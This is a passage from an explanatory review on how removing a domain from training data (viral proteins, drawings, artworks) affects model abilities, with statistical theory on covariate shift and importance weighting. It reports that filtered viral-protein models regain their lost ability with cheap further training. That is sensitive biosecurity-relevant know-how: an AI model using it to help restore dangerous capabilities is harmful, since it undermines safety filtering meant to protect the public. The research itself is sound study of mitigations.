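2. proteins from all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants;
3. all viral proteins;
4. all viral proteins and any non-viral proteins with closely related sequences, 4.8% of the database in total.

The fourth filter targets non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, a kind of missed example that could teach the model much the same thing. The 3-billion-parameter models were trained only with one of the two widest filters or with no filter.

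They used three tests, each with viral and non-viral proteins:

- *Sequence prediction* measures the loss on hidden letters in proteins held out from training.
- *Mutation effects* compares the model with laboratory experiments that measured how well many altered versions of a protein work. To score a mutation, the tester hides the affected position and calculates ln p(new amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid). The result is a correlation between the model's ranking of the mutations and the laboratory's, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The main comparison used 31 experiments on viral proteins and 186 on others.
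- *Contact prediction* asks which amino acids touch when the protein folds, although they are at least 24 places apart in the chain. Maiwald and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal attention weights. For a protein with L amino acids, the score is the share of the classifier's L most confident predictions that are correct.

Filtering made sequence prediction worse on viral proteins at every model size. At 650 million parameters, the widest filter raised the loss by 0.161 nats, which means the model gave the correct amino acid about 15% less probability on average. On non-viral proteins, filtering changed the loss by at most 0.008 nats at any size. In contact prediction, removing all viral proteins lowered the score on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points at 150 million parameters and by 2.8 points at 3 billion. The largest model's score on non-viral proteins rose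 by 0.6 points.

The mutation test shows most clearly how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models and by 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. The filtered models therefore improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on non-viral ones. The 36% figure is a rough estimate (95% interval: 13% to 60%), but even the upper end is far below 99%. Below 650 million parameters, filtering caused no significant drop in this test, presumably because the small unfiltered models had learned little about viral mutations.

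Larger language models fell further behind in the same way. The gap in viral loss also widened during training, so longer training would probably have made the effect larger. Maiwald and colleagues stopped at 150,000 steps, whereas the original ESM-2 models were trained for 500,000. However, each result comes from one training run, and some other protein models are better than ESM-2 on viral proteins, so the exact numbers may not apply to them.

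The damage also varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. In the 3-billion-parameter model trained without viral proteins, a single viral family accounted for about 77% of the increase in loss. The same family accounted for six of the 31 mutation experiments and about half of the average drop in correlation. The unfiltered models had predicted this family best, and filtering generally did more damage to families that the unfiltered model predicted better. To check that a few unusual sequences did not produce this pattern by themselves, Maiwald and colleagues measured the unfiltered model's loss on one half of each family's test sequences and the damage on the other half.

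### Restoring the removed proteins

Maiwald and colleagues then trained the filtered models further on the sequences they had removed. The 3-billion-parameter model took 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI, to match the unfiltered model's loss on viral proteins, which costs 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. The range is wide because they tested this model at only four points during the extra training. Matching the loss took less than half a percent as many tokens as pretraining. Recovering the mutation scores took roughly a third as much compute as recovering the loss.

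The extra training slightly raised the loss on non-viral proteins, by 0.011 to 0.026 nats at 650 million parameters, which is more than filtering had changed it. Otherwise, the recovery seems genuine. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the restored 3-billion-parameter model and the unfiltered one on laboratory measurements, the two performed almost identically.

Larger models take more compute to restore. A twentyfold increase in size, from 150 million to 3 billion parameters, raised the compute needed at least thirtyfold. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. Restoring a model still takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train one from scratch, and whether that fraction shrinks or grows as models grow is disputed. Their estimate leaves out the work of finding suitable sequences, an omission they consider reasonable because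 most of the relevant data is public. They also tried only one method of recovery, so others that need less compute may exist.

The tests measure how well a model makes predictions about viral proteins in general, not how dangerous a restored model would be. No benchmark yet links such scores to a person's ability to cause harm.

### Two released biology models

The developers of two prominent models had already left viruses out of the training data. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* presents a protein model with up to 98 billion parameters that learns from the sequence, structure and function of proteins together. The company released the weights of a 1.4-billion-parameter version, ESM3-open, which it had trained without a large set of viral proteins. According to Maiwald and colleagues, its developers found that the exclusion made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations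 in viral proteins but hardly affected its performance on other proteins. This agrees with the results for ESM-2.

Evo 2 works with DNA instead of proteins. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes training it on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes. The model produced only random DNA when prompted for human viruses, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*. It clearly failed unaided, but it is hard to say how much of this was due to the filter, because the developers did not train an unfiltered Evo 2, which might also have done badly on some of these genomes.

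The missing comparison also limits what later experiments on Evo 2 can show. Black and colleagues found in 2025 that further training on the excluded viral genomes improved some of the model's abilities. Maiwald and colleagues point out that without an unfiltered model, nobody can tell whether this training restored all of the ability lost through filtering or only part of it.

### Photographs without drawings

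CLIP, an image model introduced by OpenAI, learns to match pictures with captions. It can classify a new picture by choosing the category name that fits best. Its training data came from the web and contained many drawings, which could explain why it is good at recognising objects in drawings and paintings. Many researchers had instead taken this ability as a sign that CLIP had generalised from photographs. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) trained CLIP models without drawings to test which explanation was right.

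Mayilvahanan and colleagues labelled 19,000 pictures from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, as natural images, *renditions* or ambiguous. Natural images are photographs and other pictures with fine texture, while renditions are drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. The researchers trained a classifier on some of these labels and set its threshold so high that 98% of the pictures it classified as natural in a validation sample were natural. The classifier rejected more than half of the natural images but still accepted 57 million out of 200 million pictures.

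Even with such strict selection, about one selected picture in twenty was probably still ambiguous or a rendition, since the classifier's precision was 95% on a separate test sample.

The test sets needed cleaning too, because some standard collections of drawings contain photographs. The table gives the average accuracy of four models on the cleaned tests. Each model was trained on 57 million pictures.

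| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as the model trained on the random sample, but slightly more accurate on natural images. Much of CLIP's skill with drawings therefore came from training on drawings. The model without renditions still scored 17.8%, well above the 1% or so, or less, expected from random guessing on tests with hundreds of categories. Some of this remaining ability may come from renditions that were missed when the training data was filtered, but much of it probably comes from photographs. The same model scored 22.0% on the original tests, which would have overstated its ability to generalise.

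Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, the accuracy of the model trained only on natural images stayed at about 0.4 times that of a model trained on a random sample of the same size. They expect the same result for larger datasets. They varied the amount of data but not the model design, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger image models lose more from filtering, as larger language and protein models do.

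A fairly small share of renditions was enough for good performance. An estimated 8% to 14% of the random sample, or 4.5 to 8 million pictures, were renditions, and many others were ambiguous. The model trained on this sample did nearly as well as the one trained with 13 million renditions. In another experiment, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Training on photographs evidently helps a model with drawings, but much less per picture than training on drawings does.

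### Learning to paint from photographs

Image generators raise a similar question about art, although here the concern is artists' consent. In *Opt-In Art* (2024), originally titled *Art-Free Generative Models*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues asked whether a generator must train on many artworks before it can imitate a painter. They trained a *diffusion* model only on photographs. This type of model turns random noise into a picture step by step, guided by a written description.

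In one study, a collection of photographs was filtered to remove pictures whose captions mentioned art, then pictures that another model judged similar to terms for art. This left 9.11 million photographs. In samples of 10,000 pictures checked by hand before and after filtering, the number containing some kind of art fell from 315 to about 70, a residual share of roughly 0.23. Most of the remaining cases were photographs of sculptures, installations and logos. The number of paintings fell from 36 to none, but finding none in 10,000 is compatible with as many as 2,700 paintings in the whole filtered collection.

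Ren and colleagues also had to keep knowledge of art from entering through the part of the generator that processes the description. Many generators use CLIP for this, whose training data includes paintings. Ren and colleagues instead used BERT, which was trained only on text. BERT may encode the fact that Monet was a painter, but it has never processed a picture.

The generator learned each style through a small set of additional parameters trained on 9 to 50 paintings by one artist (22 on average). The training loss rewarded the model for reproducing the paintings when the description contained a special phrase for the style. It also penalised any change in the model's pictures when the phrase was absent, so that the model learned the style separately from the content.

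They did this for 17 artists and compared the results with Stable Diffusion 1.4, a generator trained on about 600 million images, many of them artworks. Given only the artist's name, Stable Diffusion produced pictures that scored 0.22 on an automatic measure of style similarity, compared with 0.34 for the art-free model after its extra training. People shown three of the artist's paintings chose the art-free model's picture as the better match 76% of the time. However, the art-free model's pictures followed the written description less closely.

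That comparison favours the art-free model, because it had just trained on the artist's paintings. In a fairer comparison, Stable Diffusion got the same extra training, and people rated the two models about equally. Stable Diffusion had also trained on far more pictures of every kind, so even this comparison does not isolate the effect of art. But the larger training set should have helped Stable Diffusion, which makes the near-tie more impressive.

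Results with another technique, StyleAligned, suggest that the art-free model did lack something before the extra training. StyleAligned transfers a style from an example picture without changing the model's parameters, and it reached a style similarity of 0.47 with Stable Diffusion but only 0.22 with the art-free model. Training on a couple of dozen examples, by contrast, was enough for the art-free model to imitate a style well.

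The model must have learned nearly everything in these imitations except the style from photographs, since 22 paintings could not teach an untrained model to draw a street with people and trees. Ren and colleagues looked for the training pictures that contributed most to some of the results. For a picture in the style of Matisse, the five most influential were all photographs, while for one in the style of Picasso they were all paintings. These are individual examples, and the method only estimates influence, but they fit the view that photographs teach a model much of what it needs for some styles and less for others.

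This result is a problem for artists who hope that leaving their work out of training data will protect their style, because a user with a few of their paintings can still get the model to imitate that style.

### What the removed domain shares with the rest

Models learned much about answering checks in chess from ordinary moves, but they didn't learn to close a ring from the rest of a molecule's notation. The protein results suggest a similar difference within one domain. Some laboratory experiments measure a mutation's effect on *stability*, or how well the protein keeps its folded shape, and others measure its effect on *fitness*, or how well the virus grows. Maiwald and colleagues found that filtering lowered scores more for fitness than for stability in models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters. A likely reason is that all proteins fold according to the same chemistry, which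 a model can learn from the proteins of bacteria or yeast. How well a virus grows depends on how it interacts with its host, and a model can learn less about that from non-viral proteins.

Fine-tuning the filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory measurements of only non-viral proteins raised its correlation on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained 0.091 behind. On another set of 16 viral experiments, fine-tuning closed only 33% of the original gap. Data from the retained domains can evidently improve a model's performance in the removed domain without fully making up for the missing data.

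Models seem to learn little about one viral family from the proteins of another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families from the training data, the damage to the 650-million-parameter model was largely limited to those families. A developer could therefore remove a few families and keep most of the model's usefulness for research on other viruses. The narrowest filter deleted about a fortieth as many proteins as the widest, but it caused nearly two thirds as much damage to sequence prediction on viral proteins overall.

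Photographs and drawings share outlines and the arrangement of parts, but differ in texture. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used texture to separate the two. Earlier research had found that image models rely heavily on texture to recognise objects, so the filter removed the pictures from which CLIP could have learned to do so without it. This may be why CLIP lost so much accuracy on drawings, which people recognise easily.

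Models seem to keep more ability in a removed domain when it has more in common with the domains that remain. The evidence is better within each medium than between them, because a halved accuracy on drawings and a correlation that is 0.12 lower on viral mutations can't be compared in a common unit. Researchers can also easily decide after an experiment that two domains must have had little in common. Before the CLIP results, one might reasonably have expected a model that had seen the outlines of dogs in photographs to recognise a drawing of one. Protein families would allow a stricter test, since researchers can calculate how similar two families' sequences are before training any model, then check whether that similarity predicts how much ability survives.

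## What does statistical theory predict where there are no training examples?

Researchers have mostly waited until after an experiment to explain how much ability survives a removal. Statisticians have long studied a simpler version of the problem, in which a model learns from inputs in one range and must predict in another. Their results show when the remaining data are enough to determine the answers in a removed domain, although the theory is exact only for models far simpler than a neural network.

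### Covariate shift

Suppose a model predicts the price of a house, the output y, from its floor area, the input x, and the training data contain few large houses. Let p_S(x) be how often each input occurs in the training data, or *source*, and p_T(x) how often it occurs where people will use the model, the *target*. Under *covariate shift*, these frequencies differ but p(y|x), the probability of each output given the input, is the same in both. Large houses sell for the same prices in the source and the target, but they are rarer in the source. Filtering looks like an extreme case of covariate shift, because it changes which inputs the model is trained on but should not change the right answer to any of them.

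The model's expected loss on the target is Σ p_T(x)·L(x), where L(x) is its average loss on input x. Multiplying and dividing each term by p_S(x) gives

Σ p_T(x)·L(x) = Σ p_S(x)·w(x)·L(x), where w(x) = p_T(x)/p_S(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the training data in which an example with input x counts w(x) times, where w(x) is called the *importance weight*. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) used the identity to fit models when, for instance, the people in a survey differ from the whole population. The identity requires covariate shift because L(x) would otherwise differ between source and target.

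If the target is the unfiltered corpus, each surviving example from the removed domain needs a weight of one divided by the residual share. The weight is about 33 at a residual share of 0.03 and 1,000 at 0.001. If nothing survives, p_S(x) is zero and no finite weight exists. The identity therefore holds only if every kind of input that occurs in the target has some chance of occurring in training, a condition called *overlap*.

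Without overlap, the formula still produces an estimate, but it leaves out the loss on the removed domain because the sum on the right covers only inputs that can occur in training. If that domain makes up 1% of the target, the weights average 0.99 instead of 1. Two models that agree on every retained input get the same estimate, even if one answers medical questions perfectly and the other answers them at random.

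Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that a distribution of training inputs determines p(y|x) only where it has nonzero probability, so the average of p(y|x) over a target distribution that extends further is arbitrary. Statisticians say that the data do not *identify* the answer there. A trained model will still give an answer, but it comes from assumptions built into the model, such as a linear relation or similar outputs for similar inputs.

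### A line fitted to half the range

A fitted line shows what such an assumption can and can't do. Take 100 training points spread evenly between x = 0 and x = 1, whose outputs follow a straight line plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The task is to predict the height of the line at x = 2. The standard error, or typical error of that prediction, is

σ·√(1/n + (2 − m)²/Σ(xᵢ − m)²)

where n is the number of points and m is their average input. With m = 0.5, the terms under the root are 0.01 and 0.27, so the standard error is about 0.53σ. If the 100 points cover the range from 0 to 2 instead, the terms are 0.01 and 0.03, and the standard error is 0.20σ.

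Removing the upper half of the range therefore multiplies the squared error by seven. The model has lost precision, but training it on 700 points from the lower half would restore it.

Now suppose that the true line bends upward just after x = 1, so that at x = 2 it is 10σ above the straight line. The prediction there is wrong by about 10σ, but the formula still gives a standard error of 0.53σ, because it uses only the positions of the training points and the noise around the line, and the bend changes neither. With 10,000 points on the lower half, the calculated standard error falls to 0.053σ, while the prediction is still wrong by about 10σ. The bend could be any size, so the error has no upper limit. In this case, the model loses knowledge that no amount of retained data can replace.

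A more flexible model does not solve the problem. The table gives the standard error at x = 2, as a multiple of σ, for three kinds of curve fitted to 100 points.

| Fitted curve | Points from 0 to 1 | Points from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Quadratic | about 3 | 0.30 |
| Cubic | about 17 | 0.40 |

Extra flexibility adds little prediction error where there are training points. Beyond them, each additional term gives the curve another way to fit the same points but reach different values. Even the cubic's large standard error doesn't account for a sudden bend after x = 1, because a cubic that is straight up to that point stays straight afterwards.

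Engineers meet this problem in practice. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested methods for giving ranges that should contain the true value 95% of the time. For example, it trained models on concrete up to 28 days old and tested them on older concrete. Five of its seven datasets had no overlap between training and test data. Across all seven, the ranges from the 11 methods that always answered contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. A twelfth method, which uses importance weights, declined to answer for 98% of the test points in the five datasets without overlap.

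What a model predicts outside its training range depends on its design. Models built from decision trees repeat a constant value, and common neural networks continue in a straight line. Lawal and colleagues found that choosing settings by their performance inside the range didn't help outside it. The correlation between improvements inside the range and improvements outside it was 0.04. By the same logic, a developer can't use a filtered model's scores in the retained domains to judge how it will behave in the removed one.

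### A bound on the error in a new domain

The best-known general result concerns classifiers that answer yes or no. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that a classifier's error rate on the target is at most

source error + ½d + λ

plus a term for sampling error that shrinks as the samples grow. The source error is the share of wrong answers in the domain where the classifier trained.

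The *divergence* d measures how far apart the two domains are for the kind of classifier in use. Any two classifiers that the training procedure could have chosen may disagree at different rates in the source and the target. The largest difference between those rates, over all pairs, is ½d, which lies between 0 and 1. If some pair always agrees in the source and always disagrees in the target, ½d is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

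The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any available classifier achieves on the two domains. If λ is large, no available classifier does well on both, so success in the source domain gives little reason to expect success in the target domain.

Full removal makes the bound useless even for very simple classifiers. Suppose each classifier answers "yes" below some cut-off and "no" above it, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2. Classifiers with cut-offs at 1 and 2 agree on every training input and disagree on every target input, so ½d is 1. If the target is a whole corpus and the removed domain makes up 1% of it, ½d is at most 0.01 and the bound can guarantee a low overall error, but that guarantee would hold even if the classifier got every question in the removed domain wrong.

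Estimating λ requires correct answers from the target domain, but researchers can estimate a quantity closely related to d without them. They train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the more accurately it does this, the further apart the domains are. Rathi and Radford's classifier could still pick out medical tokens from a filtered model's internal states, so by this measure medicine remains far from the other subjects even for a model that never learned it.

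Both terms are necessary. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010), Ben-David, Luu and colleagues proved that no learning method is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and a small divergence unless it sees correct answers from the target. In their simplest example, source and target inputs alternate along a line. Every source point has the answer "no" and every target point has the answer "yes". Covariate shift holds because no input has two different answers, and the divergence is tiny because the points are close together. The classifier that is perfect in the source always answers "no", so it is wrong nearly everywhere in the target. Giving the target inputs a very small probability in training would create overlap without changing the result, which suggests that a few documents that slip past a filter may not help much either.

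A learner can still fail in the new domain when covariate shift holds and some available classifier is good in both domains. Suppose the right cut-off is 1.5 and the training inputs again lie between 0 and 1. Every training answer is "yes", so every cut-off above 1 fits perfectly. The right classifier is available, so λ is zero, but the learner can't tell from the training data which of these cut-offs is right.

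Ben-David and colleagues also show that importance weighting can make results worse. They describe pairs of tasks that a learner can't distinguish using its data, where weighting greatly improves the result on one task and badly harms it on the other.

### When the model contains the truth

The fitted line could predict y at x = 2 because the true relationship was a line and the training points determined which one. A model is *well-specified* if some setting of its parameters gives the true p(y|x) for every input, and *misspecified* if none does. For example, a straight line is misspecified when the true relationship is a curve.

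A well-specified model doesn't need its training examples reweighted if it trains by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed outputs the highest probability. Tian (2024) argues in *Lecture 3* that, for each input, no prediction has a lower expected loss than the true probabilities. The true parameters therefore minimize expected loss however often each input occurs, so changing the frequencies doesn't change the answer that training approaches.

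Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, go further and prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor, given enough data. The model's excess loss on the target, compared with the true parameters, is on the order of

Tr(I_T·I_S⁻¹)/n

I_S and I_T are *Fisher information* matrices, which describe how sharply the loss on the source and the target rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The inverse of I_S measures how uncertain the parameters remain after training, and I_T measures how much that uncertainty matters in the target. Tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries of the product. For the line, the trace is 28 with training points from 0 to 1 and 4 with points from 0 to 2. Dividing by 100 gives 0.28 and 0.04, the squares of the two standard errors.

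This result doesn't require finite importance weights, so a well-specified model can do well even where overlap fails. Ge and colleagues analyse a linear case where the training inputs follow a bell curve in every direction. With 100 input variables, moving the centre of the target inputs ten standard deviations away only doubles the excess loss, even though hardly any target input would then resemble a training input.

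However, the theorem assumes that I_S has an inverse, so the training data must carry information about every parameter. Suppose we add a third parameter to the line, for the size of a bend after x = 1. The model now contains the truth whether or not the true line bends, but points between 0 and 1 carry no information about the new parameter. I_S therefore has no inverse, and the prediction at x = 2 could be anything. More generally, a model flexible enough to contain the truth may have parameters that the remaining data cannot determine.

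Importance weights become useful when the model is misspecified and the domains overlap. Suppose the true function is y = x², the model is a line, and the target inputs lie between 1 and 2. Only 10% of the training inputs lie in that range, and the rest lie between 0 and 1. With plenty of data, ordinary training predicts 2.8 at x = 2, where the true value is 4. Training with importance weights gives the lower range zero weight and predicts 3.8, close to the best a line can do. If a filter removes the upper 10%, no examples from the target range remain to be weighted, and the prediction is 1.8. A quadratic model would approach 4 in all three cases.

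Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, extend this result to kernel ridge regression, which can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. As the data grow, the fitted curve approaches the model's best approximation to the truth. If the model can't represent the truth exactly, which approximation is best depends on the weights. Without them, the curve fits the training inputs at the expense of the target inputs. More flexible models can approximate more truths, so weighting should matter less for them. This may explain some of the weak effects of importance weights in large neural networks. But Gogolashvili and colleagues assume that the training and target inputs overlap, so their conclusion about flexible models doesn't extend to a domain that is completely missing.

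### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

Statisticians have recently looked for weaker assumptions than a known formula. One is smoothness, but *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* notes that, for models that assume little else, training examples help at a target point only if some of them lie close to it. For instance, if a curve's height changes by at most three units per unit of x, knowing its height at x = 1 narrows its height at x = 2 only to a range of six units.

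Chen and Xia derive a bound that remains meaningful even when the training and target inputs don't overlap. They use *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution of inputs onto another while minimizing the average distance moved, and so pairs each target input with nearby training inputs. Their bound adds two penalties to the source error, one that grows with the average distance between paired inputs and one that grows with the average difference between their outputs. A developer can estimate both from samples, but the second requires correct answers from the target, so the method is more useful for diagnosing a shift than for predicting the effect of removing a domain nobody has examples of.

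The bound can also be very pessimistic. Suppose a model has learned the rule y = x perfectly from inputs between 0 and 1, and is then applied to inputs between 1 and 2, where the rule still holds. The paired inputs are one unit apart on average, and so are their outputs. If the loss is the absolute error, the bound is 2, even though the model makes no errors. Distance from the training data can't show whether a rule still holds outside that data.

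A third approach assumes that the source and target domains share hidden causes. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) treats extrapolation as recovering the variables that determine the output in the same way in both domains. For photographs and drawings, shape is such a variable, but texture is not. A model that relies on either may do well on photographs, so the assumption is more useful for explaining why a model succeeded on drawings than for predicting whether it will.

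### What carries over to language models

For a language model, x is the text so far and y is the next token. Under covariate shift, filtering would change how often each passage occurs but not what tends to follow it. This assumption fits language models poorly for two reasons.

A language model has no fixed range of inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible passages of 20 tokens, so most long passages a model is given are new to it, even when nothing has been filtered from its training data. Ben-David and colleagues point out that if the same input is unlikely to appear in both the training and test samples, any pattern of answers is compatible with covariate shift, so assuming covariate shift guarantees little. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) shows that the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the set of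 possible inputs grows, even under strong further assumptions.

These are worst-case results, and language models do handle new passages. Whether a passage lies outside the training range depends on what the model treats as similar. A chess model trained on data without any checks, for example, can still apply what it learned from other positions to positions with a check. The theory has no general way to measure this similarity before training, so Marosi and Antal had to measure corpus support by experiment.

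The second reason is that removing text can change how often an output follows an input. Suppose half of all occurrences of "a cold" are in medical text, where the next word is "virus" 10% of the time, compared with 0.2% elsewhere. Filtering out the medical text lowers the overall rate from 5.1% to 0.2%. The phrase "a cold" is still common, so there is overlap. But p(y|x), the probability of the next word given the phrase, has changed, and no weight that depends only on the phrase can restore it. Rathi and Radford's model that described a cold as a temperature below freezing had probably learned from a corpus changed in this way.

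Lawal and colleagues included a similar case, an air-quality sensor whose readings meant something different in winter. At most 1.6% of the winter data fell outside the earlier range on any single measurement. A method for detecting unfamiliar inputs would therefore flag few of them, even though the relation between inputs and outputs had changed.

Filtering single tokens can change p(y|x) more directly, because the filter may select by the output. When Marosi and Antal withheld replies to check, they selected examples by the board position, which is part of the input. The right answers in all other positions stayed the same, as covariate shift requires. When they withheld the digits that close a ring in a molecule, they selected by the output. Where a ring might close or continue, the model trained only on cases where it continued, so it learned a wrong rule instead of just failing to learn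 the right one.

The results on well-specified models apply only partly to large networks. Ge and colleagues argue that large models can represent so many relations that they are approximately well-specified. But a large network can also represent many rules that agree on the retained domains and differ in the removed one, like the line with an optional bend. The rule it learns depends on its architecture and training procedure, and the theorem doesn't cover how that rule is selected.

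The line example suggests a way to tell lost precision from lost knowledge. If the true relationship is a straight line, the model trained on half the range always needs seven times as much data as the full-range model to reach the same error. If the true relationship bends, the half-range model's error never falls below a certain level, while a full-range model that can fit the bend keeps improving, so the ratio grows without limit. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the compute slowdown in medicine grew with model size, which looks more like lost knowledge. But the filtered models' medical loss was still falling, so they had not reached a fixed limit. Removing medicine probably reduces both precision and knowledge.

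## Does giving examples a low weight have the same effect as removing them?

Giving every example of a domain a hundredth of its usual weight can have almost no effect on the finished model if the network trains on the same examples many times. Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a small image network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 pictures of each. They tried 17 settings of the class weights, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs, and trained each network for 1,000 *epochs*, or passes through the data.

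Early in training, networks with a low weight on dogs labeled far fewer test pictures "dog". The difference then shrank, and by the end most of the weighted networks labeled about as many pictures "dog" as a network trained without weights. They also tended to agree on individual pictures. On average, 82% of the 17 settings gave the same answer for a test picture, while networks with the same weights but different random starts agreed 78% of the time. The first figure is raised somewhat because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine random starts for each setting, which removes much of the random variation. Still, a 256-fold change in weight evidently affected the answers no more than a change in the random start.

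The effect of the example weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the models with the most extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to settle, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for only three or four, so the weights can still matter in an ordinary fine-tuning run.

When Byrd and Lipton deleted some of the cat pictures or some of the dog pictures from the training data, the trained networks favoured the larger class. Giving that class a proportionally lower weight should have corrected the imbalance, but it didn't.

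### Why the weights fade

The explanation starts with data that a model can classify perfectly. Let z be an example's *margin*, the model's score in favour of the right answer. The usual loss is ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is very close to e^(−z) when z is large. Multiplying this by a weight w gives

w·e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w))

A weight of 1/256 is therefore equivalent to adding 5.5 to the margin. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can reduce all the losses by scaling up its scores, so training keeps increasing the margins. An extra 5.5 matters a lot when the margin is 5 but hardly at all when it is 500. At a weight of zero, the addition is infinite, so it never becomes negligible.

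Suppose a model is trained on two examples, one at x = 0 with the answer "no" and one at x = 1 with the answer "yes". Its score for "yes" is a(x − c), where a is the slope and c is the boundary between the two answers. With equal weights, the best boundary is 0.5. If the "yes" example has a weight of 1/256, the best boundary for a given slope is 0.5 + 5.5/(2a), which moves back toward 0.5 as the slope grows. It is 0.78 at a slope of 10, 0.53 at 100 and 0.503 at 1,000. If the "yes" example is removed, nothing keeps the boundary below 1, and the model learns to answer "no" everywhere.

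With more examples, nearly all the remaining loss comes from those closest to the boundary. Training then approaches the *maximum-margin* boundary, the one that leaves the widest gap between the two classes. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain why weights can't move this boundary. A weight of ten is the same as including an example ten times, and copies of a point don't change the width of the gap. Removing the point may widen the gap if it was one of the closest to the boundary.

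Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that a linear classifier approaches the same boundary for any set of positive weights that stay within fixed limits. The weights affect only how fast it does so, and higher weights on the examples nearest the boundary can speed it up. Convergence may be extremely slow, because the bound on the remaining distance shrinks with the logarithm of the number of training steps. Halving the bound reached after a thousand steps takes a million steps. The theory therefore allows weights to matter throughout any realistic training run, but experiments such as those with cats and dogs show that their effect can fade sooner.

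In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (empirical risk minimisation, or ordinary unweighted training), Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) show a similar result for models that predict numbers, minimise the squared error and have more parameters than training examples. Suppose a model predicts θ₁ + 2θ₂ for its only training example, whose right answer is 5. Many pairs of parameters fit, including (5, 0) and (1, 2). But every training step changes θ₂ by twice as much as θ₁, because the example's inputs are 1 and 2. If both parameters start at zero, (1, 2) is therefore the only fitting pair the model can reach. The example's weight changes the length of the steps but not their direction.

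With several examples, each training step is a mixture of their inputs, in proportions determined by the weights. If no example's inputs are a combination of the others', such steps can reach exactly one set of parameters that fits all the examples. Every weighting that brings the training error to zero therefore produces the same parameters, even if the weights change during training. Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide neural networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. Real networks are narrower and may not behave this way. The proof that training does reach zero error also assumes that every weight settles above zero, so it doesn't cover removal.

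### Keeping the effect of the weights

A developer can preserve some of the weights' effect by preventing the margins from growing, for example with *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on large parameters. In the example with two points, a penalty that held the slope at 10 would keep the boundary at 0.78. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' influence on the cat and dog networks. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, did not, presumably because it doesn't penalise large parameters. Stopping training early also works, because the margins are still small.

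With both remedies, how strongly a weight of 1/256 affects the result depends on the size of the penalty or the number of epochs, and Byrd and Lipton see no obvious way to choose the right value for either setting. A small penalty may also have no effect. Zhai and colleagues prove, for the models they study, that regularisation makes a difference only if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

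Wang and colleagues change the loss function instead. They argue that the weights' effect fades because the usual loss falls exponentially as the margin grows, not because the model has many parameters. If the loss falls like 1/z, where z is the margin, a weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor that stays the same when all the scores are scaled up. With this loss and a weight of 1/256 on the "yes" example, the best boundary is at 0.94 for every slope.

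In experiments on images, reweighting this kind of loss gave up to 9% better test accuracy than reweighting the usual one, but the best weights were not always the standard importance weights. Wang and colleagues analyse mathematically a case where one class is ten times as common as the other in training and both are equally common in the test. The rarer class then needs a weight of about 1,000 instead of the standard 10. With that weight, the error approaches zero as the training set grows, while the maximum-margin classifier is wrong at least one time in eight. Their proof assumes two well-separated groups of points with many more input variables than examples, so it doesn't give a general rule for choosing weights.

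This shows that weights can work in large networks, but the problem remains in ordinary training. Language models normally use cross-entropy, the loss defined in nats at the start, which has the same exponential tail. If such a model fitted its training text perfectly, a low weight on a domain should eventually stop having an effect.

### One pass through the data

Pretraining is different because the model never fits its training text perfectly. Developers often make only about one pass through the corpus, so the model usually sees a passage too few times to memorise it. The same words can also have several continuations, and a model can't give each of them a probability of 1.

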